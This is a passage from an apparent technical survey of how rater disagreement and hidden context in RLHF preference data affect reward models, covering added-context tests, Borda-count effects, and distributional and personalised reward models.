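This works because the stories combine the features in different enough ways. In another example, an evaluator reviews four blocks of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. Since the evaluator never believes a flaw is present, their feedback is compatible with any attitude to flaws, including liking them. Adding one block in which the evaluator notices a flaw is enough to determine their attitude, even though they still miss the first flaw.

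Bare prompts about statistics have the same problem as code in which the evaluator never notices a flaw. If a rater always imagines the same mix of askers, more prompts of the same kind won't help the developer find which assumption divides the groups. The developer needs prompts that make the rater imagine a different mix.

### Stating the missing fact

The simplest way to change the mix is to say in the prompt who is asking. The developer writes one version with a beginner asking and another with a statistics student asking, then collects new choices between the same two responses. The table shows how often four kinds of rater would choose the plain response. The last row shows the rater described earlier who thinks plain explanations mislead beginners.

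| Rater | Bare prompt | Asker is a beginner | Asker is a student | Belief recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 77% | 88% | 12% | 80% beginners |
| Group 2, with a different belief | 31% | 88% | 12% | 30% beginners |
| Group 2, if it values technical detail for every reader | 31% | 31% | 31% | None |
| Thinks plain explanations mislead beginners | 31% | 38% | 12% | 80% beginners |

If a hidden prior divides the groups, stating in the prompt that the reader is a beginner closes the split, because both groups then have a 0.88 chance of choosing the plain response. If group 2 instead values technical detail for every reader, the split widens. The developer needs both versions of the prompt because the student version alone can't distinguish the rater in the last row from a member of group 1, although the two would disagree sharply about beginners.

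Together, the three versions also give an estimate of the belief itself. The gap is the log odds of choosing the plain response, and

p = (gap on bare prompt − gap for student) / (gap for beginner − gap for student)

For group 2, this is (−0.8 + 2) / (2 + 2) = 0.3. Choosing more erratically shrinks all three gaps by the same factor, and favouring the first response adds the same amount to all three, so neither habit changes the answer if the order of the responses stays fixed. (Adding a single weak clue about the asker could barely distinguish a prior from such a habit.) With 200 labels from a group on each version, the estimate would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points. If the group's preference is the same for every asker, the formula gives 0/0, and the group's belief can't be recovered but also doesn't affect its choices.

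The result can be misleading if the developer forms the groups from the same bare-prompt labels that the test uses, because some of the split then comes from luck and will shrink on any new set of labels. The developer should use other labels to assign raters to groups. Percentages can also hide a remaining difference when the context makes the answer obvious. Groups that choose a response 95% and 98% of the time seem to agree, but their gaps still differ by nearly a full point.

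Raters may overlook the added fact. If 30% of each group overlooked it in the beginner version, group 1 would choose the plain response 85% of the time and group 2 71% of the time. The remaining 14-point gap would look like a difference in values. Asking raters afterwards who had sent the prompt would show whether they had missed the fact.

### Experiments that change beliefs or context

Dandekar (2025) ran part of this test in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, examining whether raters' preferences depend on what they believe about an AI agent's abilities. These beliefs matter when raters judge a short piece of behaviour by what they expect to happen next. For example, two raters who care equally about safety might disagree about a car approaching a bend at speed if only one of them thinks the driver is skilled.

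In a study with human participants, beliefs about the AI agent significantly affected preferences, and simple interventions could shift those beliefs. If an intervention creates the difference in beliefs, differing values are unlikely to explain the resulting difference in preferences. Beliefs about who is asking might have a larger or smaller effect than beliefs about the agent.

Dandekar also derives a limit on how much worse the trained agent can perform when raters' beliefs differ from an ideal set of beliefs. In simulations, raters often did better when they did not assume that the agent would act optimally.

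Pitis and colleagues tested whether context can reverse a preference. They had GPT-4 Turbo write about 11,000 items, each with a prompt, two responses and two contexts that favour opposite responses. One prompt is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. In one context the writer is a student on a nutrition course, and in the other the writer is preparing for a business competition. One response is about vitamins and the history of the dish, and the other is about sales.

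When people saw the scenario, they agreed with the intended answer on 95 of 100 sampled items. Existing models scored between 63% and 81% with a scenario and about 50% without one, which the design guarantees. The human result shows that people can agree almost completely once they know the situation, at least when each response is written to suit one situation. Real response pairs rarely match two askers so neatly. The researchers also didn't report how much people disagreed without the scenario, so the study doesn't measure whether the scenario reduced disagreement.

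Malaviya and colleagues came closer by comparing agreement among people who saw a context with agreement among those who didn't. Agreement rose by 3 to 5 points when only the judges saw the context. When the models also saw it before writing their responses, agreement rose by 5.3, 8.7 and 3.0 points, and only the 8.7-point gain was statistically significant. For comparison, if every query had been like the p-value pair, stating that the asker was a beginner would have raised agreement on the same measure from 75% to about 90%. If the groups had differed in values instead, agreement would have stayed at about 76%.

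The small gains therefore suggest that missing context caused only part of the disagreement. The inference is loose because many of the response pairs may have suited every asker equally well. In one of the three comparisons, ties rose from 4% to 18% when judges saw the context, as would happen if the added facts made both responses look equally suitable.

Adding context also changed AI judges' verdicts more than human judges'. Human judges preferred Gemini-1.5-Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40% without context and by 51% to 41% with it. On the same queries, AI judges preferred Gemini by 53% to 39% without context, but GPT-4o by 54% to 46% with it. A developer who ran the added-context test only on AI judges could therefore overestimate how much context affects human verdicts.

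Each person in this study judged a single query, either with or without context, so no one's choices can be compared across the two conditions. The participants also were not sorted into groups beforehand. To test for a hidden prior, a developer would have to identify the groups and then check whether those groups converge.

### Context that gives away the answer

Added context can produce agreement by telling raters what to choose. Pitis and colleagues describe the extreme case, where the context names the preferred response. Predicting the preference is then trivial, and all the difficulty is in choosing the context.

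Their dataset includes a milder version of the problem. It has criteria as well as scenarios, such as a request for a formal tone that emphasises the technical aspects of C++. A criterion specifies what the judge should reward, while a scenario describes only the situation, so the judge has to work out what would help. GPT-4 Turbo chose the intended response 90% of the time with a criterion but only 75% of the time with a scenario. People did about equally well with both, at 97% and 95%.

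For the p-value pair, "the asker wants a simple explanation" gives raters a criterion. Raters who value technical detail for every reader might follow it and choose the plain response, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the groups differed only in their beliefs. "The asker has just started a first statistics course" is safer because it leaves raters free to favour an exact answer, though it may still hint at what the developer wants. Another version with an irrelevant fact, such as the asker's home town, would show how much the split narrows when raters read any extra sentence.

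Context can also change what raters pay attention to. Malaviya and colleagues asked judges to explain their choices and had GPT-4o sort the explanations. With context, judges mentioned surface features such as style, tone and length 5 to 7 percentage points less often. The judges may have learned something about the asker, or the list of requirements may have drawn their attention to content. The second would violate the assumption that added facts don't change a rater's standards. Giving raters a single sentence about the asker, without a list of requirements, should reduce this risk.

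AI judges sometimes ignore context. Pitis and colleagues told models that the ratings should be random, but one reward model, UltraRM, still agreed with the original human preferences 72% of the time, instead of the 50% expected from random ratings. If AI judges still disagree after receiving added context, they may not have used it.

### Different readings of the instruction

Telling raters who is asking won't resolve a disagreement that comes from how they interpret the instruction. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean complete may choose the technical response for both beginners and students, just as a rater who thinks technical detail is good for everyone would. Asking raters to label the same items again won't identify such a rater either.

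Psychologists study this problem under the name of measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) gives the formal definition, which dates from 1993:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Here X is a person's answer, ξ is the quantity the question is supposed to measure, g is the person's group and F is the distribution of answers. For people with the same ξ, the distribution of answers should be the same in every group. Metric invariance, one of the weaker versions, requires only that answers rise equally fast with ξ in every group, so one group may give higher scores than another at every value of ξ.

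A question shows differential item functioning when people who are alike on the trait it measures answer it differently depending on their group. To detect this, an analyst matches people from different groups on their answers to related questions and checks whether they still differ on the one under study. Suppose raters compare a plain and a technical explanation of p-values and say which is easier to follow, which is more complete, and which is more helpful. If both groups call the plain one easier and the technical one more complete, but disagree about which is more helpful, they see the same qualities in the text but differ in how they use those qualities to judge helpfulness.

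This kind of analysis requires rater identifiers and several questions about each concept, but a preference label usually records one overall choice. Hate-speech research offers a better example in *Rating the Raters* (2026), which uses ratings with separate questions about insult, humiliation, dehumanisation, violence and other features. It fits a Rasch model, which places comments and questions on a common scale, and checks whether AI raters' results depend on particular questions, their order or the identity of the people targeted.

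Finding differential item functioning doesn't show what caused it. The p-value groups would show it on "helpful" if they pictured different askers, held different values or read the word differently. A developer could first state who is asking, then replace "Which response is more helpful?" with "Which response would leave this person with a better understanding?" If the groups agree only after the second change, the wording of the instruction is the likely cause.

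Raters may obey a precise instruction even when they disagree with it. For example, a rater who values completeness will probably pick the plainer response if told to pick the one that is easier to follow. Agreement under a narrow instruction therefore doesn't prove that raters had misunderstood the broad one. In the interviews that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, a developer can ask raters what "helpful" means in the instruction and, separately, what they think a good assistant should do. If a rater's two answers differ, their labels may reflect the instruction more than their own values.

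### Choosing which fact to state

The added-context test only works if the developer has guessed the right fact. Raters might split over the asker's expertise, age, country, purpose or patience. Malaviya and colleagues generated candidates by asking language models which follow-up questions would clarify a query. They ended up with about nine questions per query, covering topics such as expertise, location, intent and level of detail. When 251 people checked a sample, they judged about 76% of the questions important. But a question can be important to the asker without dividing raters, so the list only provides candidates to test.

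Raters themselves can suggest candidates. A developer could ask, "Out of 100 people who send this prompt, how many are beginners?" If group 1 averaged about 80 and group 2 about 30, that would support a hidden prior. It makes sense to ask before raters see the responses, because a rater who has just chosen the plain response can easily justify it by saying that a beginner was asking, whether or not they had thought about it. In experiments with swapped responses, raters even defended choices they hadn't made. The question may also prompt raters to think about beginners, so the developer could ask only half of each group and compare the two halves' later choices.

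Raters' written reasons are more useful in bulk than one at a time. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) sorted raters' explanations by type of reasoning in a task where they judged whether one sentence follows from another. Raters differed in both the labels they favoured and the kinds of reasoning they used. If group 1's explanations mention newcomers far more often than group 2's across many prompts, the asker's expertise is a good candidate for the assumption that divides them, even if some explanations are rationalisations.

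Studying how raters read avoids relying on their stated reasons. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse tracking to record which parts of a prompt and its responses people read while giving preferences. Re-reading was associated with agreement between raters, while longer, looping reading paths were associated with disagreement. These traces may help distinguish a hard decision from a confident difference of opinion, but they don't show who the rater had in mind.

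Language models can also describe each group's choices. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) compresses a set of preference labels into a short list of plain-language principles, and its developers suggest this could help adapt models to individuals or groups. A developer could derive one list for each p-value group and compare them. The method might produce "prefer the simpler explanation" for group 1 and "prefer the more precise explanation" for group 2. These principles would predict the labels well, but they would make the groups appear to have different values when they differ only in who they think is asking. This can happen because the method looks for the shortest description of people's choices, whether or not that description identifies the cause.

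Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write a user profile from a few of that user's choices. With a profile based on 32 choices, their reward model predicted 76% of further choices, versus 53% without a profile and 80% with the user's true profile. But GPT-4 Turbo had also made the choices while playing five invented users, so the task was probably easier than describing real people. A profile can also mix beliefs about a situation with tastes and goals, and accurate predictions don't show which of these explains the choices.

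All these methods produce candidates that still need testing. A developer who tries nine irrelevant facts, each with a 5% chance of appearing to close the split by luck, has a 37% chance of at least one false success. The developer should therefore retest the fact that works best on new response pairs, preferably with new raters from each group.

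## Reward models that output a spread of values

Many preference datasets lack the rater identifiers and shared items that a developer needs to find groups of raters. Some researchers have therefore tried to detect disagreement from pooled labels, using reward models that output a probability distribution over possible scores for each response instead of a single score.

### One score for two groups

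In the p-value example, an ordinary reward model gives the plain response a lead of 0.16, which could come from either a divided pool of raters or an indifferent one.

Even a small lead can change the assistant's behaviour a lot. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that an ideally trained assistant gives response y with probability proportional to

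π₀(y) × exp(β × r(y))

where π₀(y) is the probability before this training, r(y) is the score, and β sets how hard the training pushes towards high scores. If the assistant gave the plain and technical answers equally often beforehand and β is 10, it would give the plain one about 83% of the time afterwards, although 46% of labels favoured the technical one.

When many responses compete, their learned scores rank them by Borda count, as Siththaranjan and colleagues proved. A response's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another response, averaged over the other responses:

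BC(a) = average over b ≠ a of P(a preferred to b)

When the scores fit the labels as well as possible, each response's predicted share of wins, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average share. Raising a response's score always raises its predicted share, so the response with the higher Borda count must have the higher score.

The theorem assumes unlimited labels, randomly chosen pairs and a freely adjustable score for each response. Real reward models calculate scores from shared features, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank a response below another that every rater likes less.

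The Borda ranking also depends on which responses the developer compares. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the plain answer to the technical one, so their Borda counts are 0.60 and 0.40. The developer then adds a clumsier paraphrase of the technical answer. The paraphrase also loses to the plain answer by 60% to 40%, and 90% of raters prefer the original technical answer to it. The plain answer stays at 0.60, but the technical answer rises to (0.40 + 0.90)/2 = 0.65 and now ranks first, although no rater's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues warn that this problem may grow as language models produce more fluent paraphrases. Taking the majority label on each pair before training leads instead to the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head majorities a response wins. The plain answer would then rank first again, but the Copeland rule ignores the size of each majority.

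Some pooled preferences don't fit any set of scores. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example in which two thirds of raters prefer response 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. Three equal groups with consistent rankings (1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2) would produce this cycle. To fit each preference, the preferred response would have to score 0.69 higher than the other, but the score differences around a cycle must add up to zero. The best-fitting scores are therefore all equal, as if nobody had a preference. A more detailed representation of the text doesn't necessarily help, because it can expose more of these cycles. On three real datasets, Dong and colleagues often found the best fit at an intermediate level of detail.

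### When the ranking departs from average value

The learned scores rank responses by their average value to raters if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response's value. Otherwise the ranking can differ, as the example of the college-admissions assistant shows.

Suppose 80% of users are well-off students who lose 1 point of value when a response mentions the Pell Grant, and the other 20% are poorer students who gain 20. Mentioning the grant is then worth 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points on average. But if everyone votes for the response they prefer, the response without the grant wins 80% of comparisons and its reward is 1.39 higher. If the poorer students gained only 3 points, the average would be −0.2 and it would be right to leave the grant out, but the labels would be the same.

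Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, for each rater, the Borda count replaces a response's value with its percentile among the candidates, so a response that changes someone's life counts for little more than one that narrowly beats the alternatives. This harms the poorer students, but they note that it can also protect against a small group with extreme preferences.

Ranking responses by average value and by Borda count can give different orders even without a majority. In one simulation, each response had a position a between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, its value was a for everyone. Above 0.8, it was 2a for half the raters and 0 for the other half. A response at 0.9 has an average value of 0.9 and a Borda count of 0.5, while a response at 0.7 has an average value of 0.7 and a Borda count of 0.8. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count.

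The mismatch is smaller if raters waver more when they care less, because a response then wins a larger share of a rater's labels the more strongly the rater prefers it. In the p-value example, the average of the two groups' gaps is 0.2, so the learned lead of 0.16 has the correct sign. For raters of this kind, *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) derives a limit on how much more the best response can be worth, on average, than the Borda winner. With values from 0 to 2, as in the p-value example, the best response can be worth at most 1.7 times as much. There is no limit if raters never waver.

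### How trained reward models score contested pairs

In theory, a reward model that gives each response a single score should at least produce a smaller score gap between two responses when raters disagree about them than when they agree. *Diverging Preferences* tested this by training reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, some on the majority label and others on every rater's label, and then scoring 500 new pairs from each dataset.

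Reward models that output a single value scored contested pairs almost as decisively as agreed ones. A model trained on HelpSteer2's combined 5-point ratings separated the two responses by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed, 1.22 when they diverged, and 1.34 when they had significant preferences on both sides. Training on every rater's label made the models less decisive on both contested and agreed pairs. On MultiPref, the average probability that the Bradley–Terry model gave the response it scored higher fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on agreed pairs. A much larger public reward model, with 27 billion parameters, gave the response it scored higher a probability of 0.76 on pairs that most raters had called ties.

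AI judges behaved similarly. One judge chose a winner on 74% of the MultiPref pairs where raters diverged and 73% of those where they agreed. This may be because responses in contested pairs often differ visibly, for instance in length, so a model that has learned a general preference for longer answers will strongly favour the longer one.

### Distributional preference learning

In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, which detects hidden context by estimating how a response's value varies with it. This variation is different from uncertainty caused by too few labels. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025), for example, calculates confidence intervals for one score that all raters share and treats differences between raters as differences in reliability. More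 labels narrow those intervals but don't remove a spread caused by differences between two groups of raters.

The mean-and-variance version gives each response a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and assumes that its values follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The chance that a rater chooses A over B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a number. As in Bradley–Terry training, each label carries a penalty of −log of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice.

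The categorical version uses a fixed set of evenly spaced values and gives each response a probability for every value:

P(A over B) = Σ_i Σ_j p(u_i | A) × p(u_j | B) × w_ij

Here w_ij is 1 if u_i is greater than u_j, 0 if it is smaller and ½ if they are equal. The penalty is again the negative logarithm. This distribution can have two peaks, one for each group of raters, whereas a normal distribution has only one.

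The researchers measure how much of the variation in value the visible text explains:

r² = variance of the means across responses / (variance of the means + average variance within a response)

If hidden context made no difference, r² would be 1. They tested the measure on HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. Combining the halves without saying which instruction applied creates hidden context with a known source.

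| Training labels | r², mean and variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the mixture, since r² was lowest on the combined data. But on the helpfulness labels, hidden context accounted for 11% of the variation in the first version and 37% in the second. An r² of 0.53 came from the mixed data in one version and from unmixed data in the other, so r² is useful only for comparing datasets under the same version of the model. In the categorical version, r² also depends on an arbitrary choice of spacing between the values. The penalty uses only their order, so uneven spacing would fit the labels equally well but give a different r².

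A developer can make the assistant cautious by scoring each response with a value near the bottom of its distribution. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer. An ordinary model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response 25% of the time. The categorical model did so 32% of the time when responses were scored by their average value, but only 13% of the time when they were scored by the bottom 1%. The categorical model's accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

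When rater disagreement comes from hidden priors, the same caution favours compromise answers. For example, an answer worth 1.0 to both p-value groups would be chosen over the plain answer, which is worth 1.1 on average but only 0.6 to group 2.

### What determines the size of the spread

For the p-value pair, the mean-and-variance formula has to produce 54%. It does so with a gap of 0.1 between the means and a combined spread of 1, but also with a gap of 1 and a spread of 10. The labels on one pair therefore determine only the ratio of the gap to the spread. This is consistent with the theorem by Saravanan and colleagues that anonymous choices don't determine persistent disagreement.

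A model can learn more by comparing the same response with several opponents. The table shows how often each of two responses with the same average value would win against opponents 2 points worse, equally good and 2 points better. Each opponent has a spread of 1.

| Response | Weaker opponent | Equal opponent | Stronger opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of 1 | 92% | 50% | 8% |
| Spread of 3 | 74% | 50% | 26% |

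The second response loses to weak opponents and beats strong ones surprisingly often. Many responses appear in only one comparison, so the model has to infer this pattern from similar texts. The inference also relies on the assumed bell shape. Even if that shape is right, the pattern doesn't show whether raters hold different stable views or each rater wavers. Siththaranjan and colleagues count a momentary lapse as hidden context too, so their spread includes both kinds of variation.

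Both versions also treat the values of A and B as independent, as if a different rater had judged each response. In the p-value example, raters who place a higher value on the plain answer place a lower value on the technical one. Suppose the categorical model had learned the correct values for each response, 1.6 or 0.6 for the plain one and 0.4 or 1.4 for the technical one, with equal probability. It would predict that 75% of raters choose the plain response. If each rater always chose the response they valued more, the true figure would be 50%.

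### Graded labels

*Diverging Preferences* improved the method by using more of what raters had recorded. Its mean-and-variance model treats a difference in value of less than 0.5 as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and more than 1.5 as a significant one, and is trained to match the share of raters who gave each answer. These fixed boundaries help determine the size of the spread. With a gap of 0.1 and a spread of 1, 14% of raters would report a significant preference, but with a gap of 1 and a spread of 10, 88% would. The model also allows for raters to value similar responses alike, although not for the opposite pattern in the p-value example.

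The researchers used AUROC to measure how well each model separated contested pairs from agreed ones. AUROC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen contested pair as more contested than a randomly chosen agreed one, so random guessing gives 0.5. Accuracy is the share of raters' choices that the model predicted correctly.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
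|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, majority label | 66% | 0.46 | 68% | 0.48 |
| Single score, all labels | 65% | 0.44 | 68% | 0.49 |
| Mean and variance, 2023 method | 53% | 0.55 | 57% | 0.57 |
| Mean and variance, graded labels | 66% | 0.62 | 68% | 0.58 |
| Distribution of 1–5 ratings | – | – | 66% | 0.65 |

The best distributional models scored about 0.16 higher than single-score models, which did slightly worse than guessing. The 2023 method detected some disagreement but predicted choices much less accurately. The best result was 0.65, so that model would still put a contested pair and an agreed pair in the wrong order about a third of the time.

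That may still be good enough to decide which items to inspect first. The researchers used the ratings model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses an AI judge. They checked these by hand and found that 21 involved a dispute over whether to comply or refuse and 8 were underspecified. The judge preferred compliance in all 21 disputes. In six of the underspecified cases, a model had asked the user for clarification, and that model lost in five of them. The researchers didn't report how often such cases occur among ordinary WildBench prompts, so the result doesn't show how much the ratings model narrowed the search.

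### Anchors

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, address the problem by asking two extra questions about each response, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. They call the answers anchors. They prove that comparisons alone leave the overall scale undetermined, because multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same number changes no prediction. Two anchors determine both quantities for each response, provided its values follow a normal distribution:

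σ = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = t₁ + σz₁

The thresholds are t₁ and t₂, and applying the inverse of Φ to the shares of judgements above them gives z₁ and z₂. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of judgements call a response acceptable and 50% call it good, its mean and standard deviation are both 1. If 69% call it acceptable and 50% call it good, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

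The formula fails when raters are sharply divided. If half call a response good, half call it unacceptable and nobody gives an answer in between, both shares are 50% and the formula divides by zero. A normal distribution cannot represent these two groups. It always puts some values between the thresholds, so fitting one to this split would make the spread ever larger.

The anchors in the experiments came from an existing reward model or from DeepSeek AI judges, with each response's score cut at two thresholds. The anchors therefore contained no disagreement between people. Human disagreement entered only through the share of raters who chose each response.

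Anchors nevertheless improved the reward models' accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test. With MultiPref as training data and a small Llama model as the base, an ordinary reward model scored 72%, a mean-and-variance model without anchors scored 73%, and versions with anchors scored between 78% and 82%. On a second test, a version with DeepSeek anchors scored 58%, compared with 59% for the ordinary model. Some of the gain on RewardBench may come from the extra information provided by strong AI judges, which the models without anchors did not receive.

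The anchors also weakened a strong correlation between the learned mean and spread, which suggests that the spread had partly duplicated information about quality. Fang and colleagues did not test whether the spread matched how much individual raters persistently disagreed.

### Distributions with several peaks

A normal distribution has one peak, so researchers have also tried more flexible outputs. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) presents a model whose score distribution can have several peaks, to represent disagreement between raters. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, assume no particular shape for the distribution. Like many image generators, their model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, in this case to produce a score. Repeating this 32 times gives an estimate of the distribution.

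Their main version learned from about 569,000 rated responses. Ratings contain more information than comparisons, because several ratings of one response show how much its raters disagree. The researchers found that 28% of HelpSteer2 responses had helpfulness ratings in separate clusters, and took this as a sign of structured disagreement. But three to five ratings can form clusters by chance. For example, if 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% of raters would give a response 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively, the distribution has a single peak, but three random ratings would still have an unused score between them about 40% of the time.

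The model's output had multiple peaks for 38% of responses whose ratings were at most 1 point apart, 56% of those whose ratings were 2 or more points apart, and 63% of those with both low and high ratings. The model therefore detects disagreement but also raises many false alarms. If a developer flagged every response with multiple peaks, about 53% of the flagged responses would have ratings at least 2 points apart, compared with 43% of all responses.

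A second version, trained on comparisons, can produce peaks even without distinct groups of raters. It assigns a fixed high target to every chosen response and a fixed low target to every rejected one. A response that half the raters chose would have both targets, and so two peaks, even if every rater had chosen at random.

The spread was more useful as a measure of confidence. When Wang and colleagues dropped the model's least certain 30% of decisions, its accuracy on one set of helpfulness comparisons rose from 81% to 88%. A developer could send the uncertain cases to people.

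Extreme disagreement remains hard to detect. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026), models predicted higher variance for items with higher actual variance, but their predictions stayed close to the middle of the range, so they underestimated disagreement on the most contested items. Models that predicted the whole distribution of ratings often ranked items by disagreement better than those that predicted only the variance.

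### Who is on each side

Even a perfect estimate of the spread for every item would not identify the groups. Suppose 54% of raters prefer the plain response to a statistics question and 54% prefer the plain response to a medical question. The share who prefer the plain response both times could be anywhere from 8% to 54%. If it is 54%, the raters split the same way on both questions. If it is 8%, another 46% prefer the plain statistics response and the technical medical one, and the remaining 46% prefer the reverse.

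Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, openly accept this limit. They train several weighted reward functions so that the total weight of the functions that score one response above another matches the share of raters who prefer it. The method needs no rater identifiers, and they prove that a small set of functions can match the shares closely. Each function gives one consistent ranking, so a developer can train a separate assistant on each. But infinitely many mixtures of raters would produce the same shares, and the functions need not correspond to any real group. One function might combine group 1's preference on statistics with the opposite group's preference on medicine, even if no rater holds both.

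## Reward models conditioned on the rater or group

If every label includes a rater identifier, a reward model can link a person's choices across items and give different people different scores for the same response. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes the benefit as a game in which a player picks a response and wins if a randomly drawn person prefers it. A player who learns who the person is before picking wins more often, just as knowing the groups made the p-value labels easier to predict.

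Developers can represent a rater in several ways, which differ in how much information a new rater must provide and whether the representation can capture a hidden prior.

### A reward model for each group

The simplest design is the mixture of Bradley–Terry models already used to find the groups. Each group k has its own scores r_k, and the prediction for rater i averages over the groups:

P(rater i chooses A over B) = Σ_k γ_ik × σ(r_k(A) − r_k(B))

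Here γ_ik is the probability that rater i belongs to group k. The rater who chose the plain response in four of five pairs belongs to group 1 with probability 0.93, so the model gives a 74% chance of another plain choice. The model needs only a few labels from a new rater and no retraining, but it assumes that everyone holds one of a few fixed priors.

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, make the weights depend on the prompt x instead of the rater:

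P(A over B) = Σ_k w_k(x) × σ(r_k(x, A) − r_k(x, B))

MiCRo trains on pooled labels without rater identifiers, so its components are not tied to particular groups of people. A component may equally represent a criterion, such as clarity or humour, that matters more for some prompts than for others.

Shen and colleagues also used criteria in their experiments, splitting two datasets by attribute and treating each attribute's ratings as a separate source of preferences. They then trained the weights on 50 examples per attribute in which the prompt stated what the user wanted. Accuracy was 78.3% on HelpSteer2, compared with 76.3% for a single reward model, and 82.2% on the context dataset built by Pitis and colleagues, compared with 65.9%. When they trained on a much larger pool of general preferences and tested on the same context dataset, the lead shrank to 1.1 points (81.1% against 80.0%).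 These contexts were mostly instructions about what to reward, so the results don't show that the model can infer what a user needs from the fact that the user is a beginner.

In robotics, a reward model with several components does not necessarily model differences between raters. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained four reward components on crowdsourced labels that often conflicted, and weighted the components by the robot's movements. The model had the highest average score in each of three sets of simulated tasks. But it adds the weighted components into one score per movement, so it predicts the same preference for every rater.

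### A vector inferred from past choices

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, do without a fixed list of groups. Variational preference learning (VPL) describes a rater by a vector z and scores responses with r(x, y, z). A second network, the encoder, reads some of the rater's labelled pairs and returns a probability distribution q over z. Training minimises

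average over z from q of [−log P(rater's choice | z)] + KL(q, prior over z)

The first term favours vectors that predict the rater's choices. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises distributions that are far from a shared starting distribution. Once a new rater has labelled a few pairs, the encoder computes their vector, again with no retraining.

Preference labels determine only relative scores, and Poddar and colleagues found that the scale of the learned scores varied widely with z. This made it harder to train one assistant for everyone, so they replaced each score with the average probability that the rater would prefer the response to others. This average always lies between 0 and 1. It is in effect a Borda count for one person, so a response's score depends on which other responses it is compared with.

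All the raters in the VPL language experiments were simulated. In one test, one rater always preferred the more helpful response and the other the more honest one, according to existing scores, and the researchers removed pairs on which the two agreed or were undecided. A small model with VPL predicted 74.8% of choices correctly, while a pooled Bradley–Terry model predicted 49.8%. A pooled model can't beat a coin flip when two equally common raters always disagree, so this result shows that the encoder can tell opposite raters apart, but not how much VPL would help on ordinary data. With four raters, who agreed on some pairs, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%.

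A rater vector can also mix beliefs with values. With data from bare prompts only, the encoder would assign group 2 raters the same distribution over z as raters who value technical detail for every reader. The model then cannot predict that only group 2 will switch preferences when a prompt says a beginner is asking.

### A few shared dimensions with personal weights

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, score each response on a small number of dimensions that all raters share, and give each rater a set of weights:

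r_i(x, y) = Σ_b w_ib × R_b(x, y)

The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The developer trains the dimensions R_b and the weights together on data from many raters. For a new rater, they keep the dimensions fixed and fit only the weights, which is a small regression. Barreto and colleagues use the same kind of weighted sum. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) adds starting weights learned across raters, so a few labels are enough to adjust them. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) applies a similar idea inside the network, where each rater's adjustment is a shared matrix multiplied by a smaller personal one.

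The p-value example fits this formula exactly. If the first dimension is a response's value to a beginner and the second is its value to a student, then group 1's weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and group 2's are 0.3 and 0.7, which are the groups' beliefs about who is asking. But training doesn't label the dimensions. They could equally be simplicity and completeness, and the same weights would then describe what each group values in a response. LoRe also gives a rater the same weights on every prompt, but a rater who expects beginners to ask about statistics may expect experts to ask about medicine.

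Barreto and colleagues derive a bound that helps with planning data collection. With m raters and n labels from each, the gap between a model's error on the training data and its error on the whole population shrinks roughly in proportion to

√((W/n + B) / m)

W is how much the model's error varies from item to item for the same rater, and B is how much its average error varies between raters. Collecting more labels per rater reduces only the contribution from W. If W and B are equal, 1,000 raters with 10 labels each give about a third of the gap that 100 raters with 100 labels each would give. For a fixed total number of labels, the bound is smallest with a single label from each sampled rater, but one two-way choice per person is generally not enough to recover the groups.

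By the same analysis, pooling is better when raters all agree, because distinguishing between them has no benefit and a model that does so generally needs more data to reach the same accuracy.

### Correcting how raters use the scale

Some differences between raters are only scoring habits. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, leaves the reward model unchanged and fits a straight line for each rater j:

rating = α_j × r(response) + β_j + noise

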